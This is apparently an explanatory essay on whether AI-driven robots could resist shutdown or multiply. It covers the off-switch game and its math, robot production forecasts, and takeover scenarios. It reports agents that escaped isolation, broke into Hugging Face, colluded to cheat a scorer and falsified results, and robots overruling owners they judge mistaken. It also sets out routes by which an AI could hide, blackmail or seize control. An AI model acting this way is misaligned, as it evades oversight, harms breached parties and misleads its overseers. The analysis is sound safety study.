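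Carlsmith thinks that the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that AI systems will be so capable that they could take over very easily and in many different ways. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check its work and make spares. This plan makes sense only if taking over involves almost no effort or risk. People also live among others who don't share their aims, but few try to seize power by force, because they would probably fail and can usually get more of what they want by working and trading.

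A system may also have learned to avoid lying or hurting people, which would count against any plan that involves either. Very capable systems might find a plan that gets around these inhibitions. Weaker systems have fewer options, so even imprecise training might be enough to restrain them. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI system's motives well enough.

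His framework is less reassuring about small acts of resistance by household robots than about rebellion. Suppose the only penalty for a failed attempt is that the owner presses the button again, so that failing is worth 7.9 instead of 0. The robot would then need only about a 5 per cent chance of success for resisting to be worthwhile. A robot that finishes the last few plates before it obeys is in roughly this position. Makers can change these values without changing the robot's goal by making stops brief and routine and tampering easy to detect. But routine stops won't help when people want to switch a robot off for good.

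### The off-switch game

Russell's own answer is to change the robot's purpose to realising human values. The robot would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth researcher, works out what follows when such a robot has an off switch.

The game is played by a person and a robot. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Each outcome is scored by its value to the person, and the robot tries to maximize that score. A "belief" in this game is a set of probabilities, so the robot doesn't need to have a mind.

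Suppose a robot is about to throw away a pile of papers on the kitchen table. With probability 0.6 the papers are rubbish, and clearing them is worth +50 to the owner. With probability 0.4 she needs them, and losing them is worth −40. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 40 = 14$$

If it waits for an owner who always judges correctly, she lets it clear the rubbish and stops it from taking papers she needs:

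$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 0 = 30$$

Waiting is better by 16, which is exactly the expected loss from throwing away papers she needs. The robot leaves its switch alone because the owner's decision contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version. If *U* is the value of the action to a person who judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

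$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}$$

In the example, the two terms are 30 and 16, and the advantage is the smaller one, 16. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

The result assumes that the person has a reason for pressing the switch. If lightning switched robots off at random, the robot would learn nothing about the papers by leaving its switch exposed. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach at best produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

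People do make mistakes, of course. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of papers they are, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 50 - 0.4e \times 40 = 30 - 46e$$

This is more than 14 only when *e* is below about 0.35. Above that, the robot calculates that it would serve the owner better by not letting her decide.

The kind of mistake also matters, because in this example stopping good actions lowers the value of waiting more than letting through the same share of bad ones. Let *a* be the share of good actions that the owner stops and *b* the share of bad ones that she lets through. Waiting is then worth 30 − 30*a* − 16*b*, so it is better than acting only when 30*a* + 16*b* is less than 16. The robot should therefore consult an owner who never stops a good action, even if she misses most of the bad ones, but not one who stops more than 53 per cent of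 the good ones, even if she catches every bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the robot's beliefs with a bell curve and assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. In this solution, the robot's choice depends on five statistics, which it would still have to estimate correctly for the people it lives with.

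### A robot that is too sure of itself

The most serious objection is that the robot's willingness to wait disappears as it becomes more certain. If it is sure that the papers are rubbish, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the owner might make a mistake. The table keeps the values of +50 and −40 and varies the probability that the papers are rubbish.

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Waiting pays if she errs less often than |
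|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 | 30 | 35% |
| 90% | 41 | 45 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.1 | 49.5 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 49.91 | 49.95 | 0.08% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will therefore overrule anyone whose decisions it expects to be wrong one time in a hundred. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can about what people want, their instructions give it no new information. Russell replies that the machine may never become completely certain about human values. That rules out the extreme case, but the table shows that a robot doesn't need to be completely certain to stop waiting.

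A better reply is that ignoring the owner does no harm on average if the robot's probabilities are right. If the robot is right 99 times in 100 and she is right less often, she is better off when it acts, at least by the game's scoring. The danger arises when the robot's confidence is unjustified, which is also when people most need the switch. Being able to stop one's own robot, even mistakenly, also has value, which the game leaves out unless someone adds it to the score.

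The robot may also have the wrong model of the person. Suppose it expects the owner to be wrong half the time when she is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. It calculates that waiting is worth 7 and throws the papers away, although waiting was actually worth 27.7. Or its list of things people care about may not include old letters, and it will then treat her pressing the switch as a mistake. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, raised this kind of objection in 2018. Programmers can reduce the risk by giving robots a wide range of possible values and a high estimate of people's reliability, but they have to get both roughly right before the robot is switched on.

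A robot should sometimes ignore a person who tells it to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Household robots would often work with small children or people with dementia. If a man with dementia tells a care robot to stop while it is giving him his medicine, the robot's maker has to decide in advance whether it should obey. If the robot decides for itself, it has a reason to disregard anyone it judges to be confused, and its judgment might be wrong.

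*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where people and robots know different things. A robot might detect gas in the cellar and leave the dinner to burn while it goes to close the valve. An owner who sees only the smoke will reach for the switch. Her decision is reasonable given what she knows, but stopping the robot would be disastrous. The robot could tell her about the gas first, but she would then have to decide whether to believe it. The switch can also help when the owner knows something the robot doesn't, because the robot's plan could be disastrous even if it understood her wishes perfectly.

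Somebody would have to build a robot to perform the game's calculation, and the result is no reassurance about robots that don't perform it. The formula for training π0.7, for example, contains no estimate of what the robot's owner values or how often she is wrong.

### Whether present robots meet the assumptions

A policy trained to imitate movements meets few of the conditions for resisting shutdown. For example, π0.7's training gives it no penalty for leaving a shirt half-folded when someone switches the robot off. The policy has no evident plan beyond its task, although nobody can confirm that by inspecting its weights.

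Developers now combine such policies with models that plan. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and lets robots work as a team. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that such a task can involve hundreds of decisions. A separate vision-language-action model controls the robots' movements.

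Minutes of planning are enough for a robot to fetch coffee and, in principle, to take account of somebody walking towards its off switch. But the planner is still poor at judging how far through a task it is. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a test in which the model had to assign each frame of a video to one of five stages of completion. It was right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The robots' skills were also narrower than the planning might suggest. Google had specifically trained the system for every task in its launch video, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

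Google went further in October, when it showed a general-purpose model controlling robots directly. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon, the company's frontier model, used a simple robot arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. A camera on the arm's wrist supplied a picture with a centimetre grid laid over it. Argon wrote a short comment and a command, such as an instruction to grasp at a certain point. The arm carried out the command, and Argon checked the new picture before giving the next one. A job could take between two and twenty of these rounds, depending on how much care it needed.

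In another of Rao's demonstrations, Argon used a Spot robot dog with an arm on its back to put drink cans in a pedal bin. Argon built a simulated copy of the bin and practised balancing on three legs, then had the real robot step on the pedal and drop the cans in. Argon also scored 87 per cent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical space. GPT-6 Astra has controlled simulated arms too, but less successfully than the specialist OmniAct. Specialist policies continue to improve, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google's newest in November.

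These general models come much closer to meeting the assumptions. Argon showed a kind of foresight when it practised with the bin in simulation before risking the real action. Such models have also learned from enormous amounts of text, which very probably includes discussions of robots and off switches. Whether a model connects that knowledge with the robot it is controlling depends partly on what people tell it. Rao's published instructions for the arm explain the grid and the available commands but don't mention a switch.

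Argon's goal in that demonstration ended when the napkin was in the mug. Home robots will probably receive standing instructions such as "keep the kitchen tidy", which never end and so give a planner more reason to consider the future. Unlike a plain policy, Argon moved the arm by writing commands for a computer to run, so what else it could do depended on what that computer allowed.

Google has begun to test related behaviour with a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Dutchcowboys, it measures whether the reasoning model can refuse unsafe actions by the movement model, and whether the robot asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help resembles the waiting move in the off-switch game. A robot could do well on this benchmark and still ignore an order to stop when it is sure of itself, so makers need to test that separately. In software tests, some language models have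 interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, though the results varied with their instructions.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Stronger evidence comes from an unstaged incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, programs in which a model pursues a task by issuing commands on a computer. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and says that no human directed these actions.

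METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

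As far as investigators could tell, the agents' motives were narrow. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while exploring what it could do.

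OpenAI attributes much of this to persistence. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents spent days breaking into other people's systems without improving their scores.

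This is close to what Omohundro and Hinton described. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. They also adopted one another's goals. One agent recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused, but another then signalled it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

The incident is poor evidence that the agents had an urge to survive. Greenblatt reports that agents recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs so that the others could learn from how the scorer responded. The instrumental argument can account for this. Staying in operation is useful only while it serves the goal, and these agents had adopted a goal that others could pursue without them. Individual robots in a fleet with a shared goal might likewise put up little resistance to being switched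 off, while the fleet remained hard to stop.

The agents interfered with oversight. They tried to alter the records of what they had done, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified results. Greenblatt adds that the falsifications were easily noticed tests, that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records. But a false record can mislead the person who reads it even if the agent meant it for an automatic scorer.

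People regained control, so the incident was not a loss of control in the strict sense. After an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the activity, the company began stopping the test runs, and it later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. The incident also shows that people can be slow to notice, since the alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Earlier that month, OpenAI's security team had cleared the message board while repairing the system it ran on, without realising what the board was, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

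All of this depends on data OpenAI supplied. METR and Redwood, which accepted no payment, examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards worked. Judgements about the agents' motives rest largely on their written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them.

### What carries over to robots

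The July agents had several things that a household robot lacks. They were good at breaking into software, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and some used an enormous amount of computing on a single task. More than a thousand of them were working at the speed of software. A robot that blocks someone's hand has to do it in front of that person, with a body that is still clumsy. Dutchcowboys reports that Google's system screwed a bulb into a lamp in only 36 per cent of attempts, and Rachman and colleagues describe versatile AI robots as glitchy.

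The way the agents arrived at their sub-goals carries over to robots much better, because it came from the kind of model that companies are now connecting to them. A robot with a frontier model as its planner might respond to an impossible chore as those agents responded to an impossible task, by trying things that nobody had approved. Impossible chores are common in homes, such as removing a permanent stain or opening a cupboard whose key is lost. The robot's body would limit what it could do in the room, but its planner might be able to do much more through its access to other computers. The evidence from July applies most directly to that access.

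The body may become less of a limitation. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in people's daily lives within five to ten years. To prepare, a maker can start by addressing the persistence that OpenAI identified. If training rewards only a clean carpet, the robot gains nothing by reporting that the stain won't come out, and it loses the reward if it stops when its owner tells it to. The maker could instead give partial credit for reporting the problem, full credit for stopping when told to, and none for cleaning the carpet by doing something the robot had no permission to do.

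## Whether robots could multiply without people, and whether an AI needs them to take control

The harm a badly trained planner could do with robots depends partly on how many there are and whether people still make them. Premise 4 is that robots can improve and multiply without people. AgiBot's fleets improved their shared policy only because people chose the tasks and marked the attempts. Multiplying without people is harder still, because it takes mines, power stations and factories that run without workers.

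Whether robots could multiply without people and whether an AI system would need robots to take control are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Robots that build other robots might still obey every order they receive, and an AI system might come to control a country without operating any robots.

### Factories that build factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, sets out how robots might multiply. Its title adapts the older phrase "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems able to do AI research would build better AI systems, which would then do better research. In an industrial explosion, robot factories would build more and better robot factories.

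In the first of three stages, AI systems direct human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that software can watch them work and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double what each worker produces, that better management would triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the total again. Together these come to roughly a tenfold increase, which happens only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

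In the next stage, robots replace the workers, and growth becomes self-reinforcing. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself. Instead, a whole network of factories reproduces, including some that make parts for the machines that make other machines. A household robot built by such a network couldn't assemble another robot in the garage.

The last and most speculative stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to move in this direction because small things, such as bacteria, reproduce faster than large ones.

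Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than the tasks of AI research, and there is less data on how people do them. They also think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them.

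### How long a doubling would take

The robot doubling time is how long an industry staffed by robots would take to double the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, both assuming that cheap AI can already run the robots and factories.

One way is to ask how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they used, which gives

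$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

This calculation treats all manufactured goods, including biscuits and medicines, as if they could be used to build factories. It also leaves out wages and the time it takes to build a factory. Davidson and Hadshar think that working day and night would more than offset the labour costs, and that AI management could make the factories two to four times as productive. Their final estimate is a year or less.

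The other way is to estimate how long a humanoid would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock could do three times as much work, and one that was also as good as the best workers could do double that, which would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which its owner might spread over ten years. An industry that doubled every year would have to pay for its new factories much sooner, and building them in a hurry would cost more. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to one to two years, and replacing human planners with cheap AI then shortens it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

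The paper's main text suggests that the first doubling would take about a year, while its appendix suggests a few years. Either would be faster than the most recent doubling of the world's robots, which took six years according to the paper.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from statistics on the whole US economy. Damon Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, wrote it for the online magazine AI Frontiers. He used US government input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder replaced the workers in his model with robots and chips, then calculated how fast all the industries could grow together without any running short.

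For example, an industry with equipment worth 80 might produce 100 a year and spend 20 of that on materials and repairs. If it turns the other 80 into new equipment, it doubles in a year. If people take half of the 80 for their own use, the equipment grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in about 20 months. Binder's figures are very similar, with doubling taking roughly a year at full speed and 20 months if the economy reinvests half of its output.

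Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be of little use without workers to run them, but that limit would disappear if factories could make the workers too.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the factory-value method, so the estimates aren't fully independent, and both rely on American data about factories that employ people. Binder also assumes an AI that can do any job a person can, at a competitive cost, and says that current systems are not close to this. His annual doubling is what might happen once such an AI exists, so it isn't a forecast for the robots now on sale.

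Even then, growth would start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

### From 82,000 robots to a billion

The projection of 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 can serve as a starting point. If the number doubles every *T* years, the time to get from *N*₀ robots to *N* is

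$$t = T\log_2\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Going from 82,000 robots to a billion takes about 13.6 doublings, or roughly 14 years at one doubling a year and 7 years at two. The starting number hardly matters, because beginning with 50,000 would add only 0.7 of a doubling.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double more quickly over time, because manufacturers usually cut their costs as they gain experience. From studies of other industries, they estimate that the number would double one to five times before growth became twice as fast. The table includes two such cases and two recent production trends from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI.

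| Doubling time | Years from 82,000 to a billion |
|---|---|
| 98 months, the recent trend for robotic arms | 111 |
| 1 year | 13.6 |
| 6 months, the recent trend for humanoids | 6.8 |
| 1 year at first, halving after every five doublings | 8.4 |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.7 |

Denain and Rivière consider the trend for humanoids unreliable because it started from very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

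The accelerating cases can't continue for ever, since the calculation in the last row gives an infinite number of robots after six years. Davidson and Hadshar base a limit on the sunlight reaching the Earth, 5 per cent of which could power about 100 trillion humanoids if they were as efficient as human bodies. Extending the cost trend that far gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. A robot industry that doubles in less than a second is absurd, so the trend can't be a reliable guide that far beyond the data. Fruit fly populations, which can double in days, are better evidence that very fast growth is physically possible, but they don't show how to design a factory that could achieve it.

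Robots might not need to reproduce for their number to reach a billion. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that there could be over a billion humanoids by 2050. To get there from 82,000 in 2026, the number would have to double about every 21 months, with people still working in the factories.

### What would have to keep up

To grow 12,000-fold, the robot industry would need enough chips, motors, metals, electricity and factory space at every doubling. It could take some of these from other industries at first, but would then have to expand the supply. If any essential part ran short, the number of robots could grow no faster than the supply of that part.

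Reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that trade speed for strength, are likely to run short first. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's entire output of high-precision reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A manufacturer making 82,000 humanoids a year would reach that limit before its output had doubled three times. But they think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under very strong demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

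Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory also takes at least six to nine months in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if suppliers expanded aggressively. Their estimates leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after makers have delivered many capable machines.

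A factory's planned capacity is also a poor predictor of its output. IEEE Spectrum describes Agility Robotics' plant in Oregon as capable of building over 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière put its actual output at between 150 and 500.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd suggests making robots in car factories, many of which switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing around 1.5 tonnes. Using half that weight for 80-kilogram robots would yield about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion, perhaps within five years. But weight is a poor measure of how hard a robot is to make. By Denain and Rivière's count, a billion humanoids would need about 6 billion planetary reducers, one of the main types of reducer, which is 2,000 times current output. Todd says the scale-up could take much longer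 and asks readers who know about manufacturing to help check his estimate.

Power and minerals are less of an obstacle. Todd estimates that Tesla's Optimus uses 0.3 kilowatts, so a billion of them working around the clock would use a little under a tenth of the world's electricity, not counting any data centres running their control software. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, but he thinks an economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power could still double about every two years.

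The design of robots may take longer to improve than their supply. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms, while an average man's can lift 20 or more. AI could suggest better artificial skins and muscles, but engineers would still have to test whether they survived a month of hard use, and simulation is an imperfect substitute for that. A reader replied that a very capable AI could steer existing robots as human teleoperators do. That would reduce the need for training data, but the robots' hands would be no stronger.

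Binder thinks governments could slow the process by refusing permission but would struggle to stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. He may be right about countries that merely host factories, but a country that makes a scarce part has more influence, because its refusal affects everyone who needs that part.

### Taking control without robots

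In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a "major misconception" that an AI system would need robots to seize control. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan were not unusually strong but used words to get millions of others to fight for them, and an AI system can produce words too.

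Ord describes one way an AI might take control. The system copies itself to badly protected computers around the world so that nobody can delete it. It then takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and uses the money, blackmail or propaganda to recruit people. From there it might manipulate political leaders or develop new weapons. Human criminals have already done most of the early steps, so that part of his account is stronger than the later part. Ord wrote in 2020 that no existing system could do any of this. OpenAI's agents have since broken into other people's computers without human direction, but that is far short of running a criminal network or a country.

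Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. An AI could likewise get people's help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or just by asking. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had made no effort to recruit them.

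Yudkowsky and Soares also think robots would be easy to obtain. A capable enough AI could hack them or persuade people to hand them over, and companies might willingly put one in charge of a fleet. The longer it takes to develop such an AI, the more robots there will be for it to use. But they think a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

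These arguments are about gaining power, and they assume human help. Ord's dictators needed soldiers and farmers for as long as they ruled. An AI system in their position would need people to repair its power lines and make its chips, and those people might stop working.

In the essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, argues that whether an AI needs robots depends on the outcome. An AI could kill everyone and destroy itself in the process without any robots. It could also rule over people without robots by forcing them to work for it. But to rule a world without people, it would need robotic infrastructure that runs without human help.

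In Turchin's scenario, an AI gains control of one country through human front men, builds up robot industry there and only then attacks the rest of the world. The building stage is the most dangerous for the AI, because other countries might notice and bomb its factories or cut off its electricity. He estimates that this stage might take around a year and that chip plants would be the main difficulty, but he also says the infrastructure would have to become about as large as the whole world economy. On Binder's figures, a fully automated economy would only double in size in a year, so an AI that began with one country's industry would probably have to hide its plans for much longer than that.

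### How long an AI would depend on human labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a test of AI independence in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new data centres. Cotra says that an AI might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. But it would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last of them, or it would destroy itself too.

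In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when that could happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

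They differ partly over what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, in which case better AI would quickly make the existing bodies more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A visit to Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches, also influenced him. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

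Lee's strongest point is about repairs. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out isn't worth buying. Wear also affects the doubling time. If each robot's share of the work produces *b* new robots a year, and robots last *L* years on average, their number grows at the rate

$$g = b - \frac{1}{L}$$

If a robot population adds one new robot a year for each existing one, and robots last three years, the population doubles in about a year. If they last 18 months, doubling takes about two years. If they last only one year, the population never grows, because every new robot replaces a broken one. Repairs can extend a robot's life, but a person or another robot has to do them.

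Lee thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a good enough prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. The 14 years in the example of annual doubling falls within that range. He therefore seems to disagree with the optimists less about how fast production can grow than about when a robot worth producing in those numbers will exist.

Many tasks also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.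 The argument from profit is strongest for chip plants, where the profits are enormous. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, points out that companies have less incentive to automate the thousands of smaller suppliers. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do that work.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI population would need in the meantime. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions today, and suggests that millions of robots might one day manage with thousands. Lee thinks it would take far more, because even if robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there for the remaining 1 per cent, and the same would be true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

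Binder argues that if such bottlenecks leave people needed for one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is true if the workers can go wherever the tasks are. But Lee's miner can't also work on a telephone pole in Ohio, so many places would run short of workers long before the world as a whole did.

The number of people an AI needs also matters for security. An AI that needs tens of millions has to keep much of a society working for it, and many of those people could refuse. One that needs only a few hundred could rely on volunteers or hostages. Cotra wants someone to map the whole process of making and powering AI, and then track how many people it requires.

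Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would expect it sooner if the number of humanoids rose quickly, even if their hands remained poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. The jump in shipments in 2026 is some evidence for Cotra's side. But so many of those robots went to shows and laboratories that the jump is little evidence about repair costs, which Lee particularly wants to see.

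### If robots become common first

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, asks what would change if robots filled homes and factories before anyone built a superintelligent AI (ASI). Widespread robots would give such an AI bodies to use at once and could help it protect its data centres. But if it could take over easily without them, they would add little to the risk. The person asking had found almost no discussion of this. Others had argued that an AI could take over without robots, but had not considered how much more likely robots would make a takeover.

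The answer depends on how likely a takeover is without robots. Suppose an AI system tries to take control and would succeed without robots with probability *q*. If robots would turn a failed attempt into a successful one with probability *s*, they add

$$(1-q)s$$

to the chance of success. With *s* at 20 per cent, robots add 1 percentage point for someone who puts *q* at 95 per cent, and 19 points for someone who puts it at 5 per cent. People who find Ord's argument completely convincing therefore have less reason to worry about robots than people who doubt that an AI could gain power through words and hacking alone. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability.

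The working paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* describes the combination of human-level AI and widespread, capable robots as a national security risk, but says the benefits of advanced robots are likely to outweigh the risks in many contexts.

Household robots would be useful to an AI trying to take power, but not essential. They could watch people in their homes and physically restrain or attack them. Turchin generally expects only nanotechnology to give an AI advantages such as surprise and independence from people, but he names a world with a robot in every household as one of the few exceptions where an AI might have them. But an AI could use the robots this way only after breaking into them or their makers' servers.

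An AI would need robots to survive without people, but most of them would work outside the home. Binder expects an automated economy to rely on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. A household robot that can do almost any physical task, rather than only clean kitchens, might be useful in a power station if someone or something sent it a new policy and got it to the site. Large numbers of household robots would also help indirectly, because the factories making them would already be producing motors and reducers on an enormous scale.

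Some readers of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, have suggested deliberately keeping AI dependent on people. One proposed a rule that only on-site operators may control repair robots, never anyone over the internet. The reader argued that this would still make economic sense if each operator could supervise up to ten robots. Another reader objected that the rule would have to apply everywhere to make a difference, and that companies and countries would have strong economic reasons to break it.

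## How such scenarios are assessed

To judge whether a rule that keeps people in charge of repair robots is worth the money, policymakers need some idea of how likely robots are to escape control. No robot has ever done so in the strict sense, so assessors have no past cases to count. They instead borrow methods from forecasting, product safety and software testing, most of which work best on events that happen fairly often.

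### Multiplying the steps

The five premises suggest a simple calculation. An assessor estimates the probability of each one and multiplies them:

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_5) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1,A_2)\cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1,\dots,A_4)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If every factor is 0.8, the product is 0.33, and if every factor is 0.5, it is 0.03. Two people who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach final probabilities that differ tenfold.

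Assessors have to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an assessor separately gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.5, but one breakthrough in AI would bring about all five and nothing else would. The probability of the conclusion is then 0.5, but multiplying the five estimates gives about 0.03. The real steps are less tightly linked, and some links may lower the risk. For example, robots that learn quickly from people might also be easier to teach to stop.

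The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which is about advanced AI in general. He estimated six probabilities for the period up to 2070.

| Step, given the ones before it | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
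| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This continues until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Raising the two 40 per cent estimates to 60 would give about 12 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

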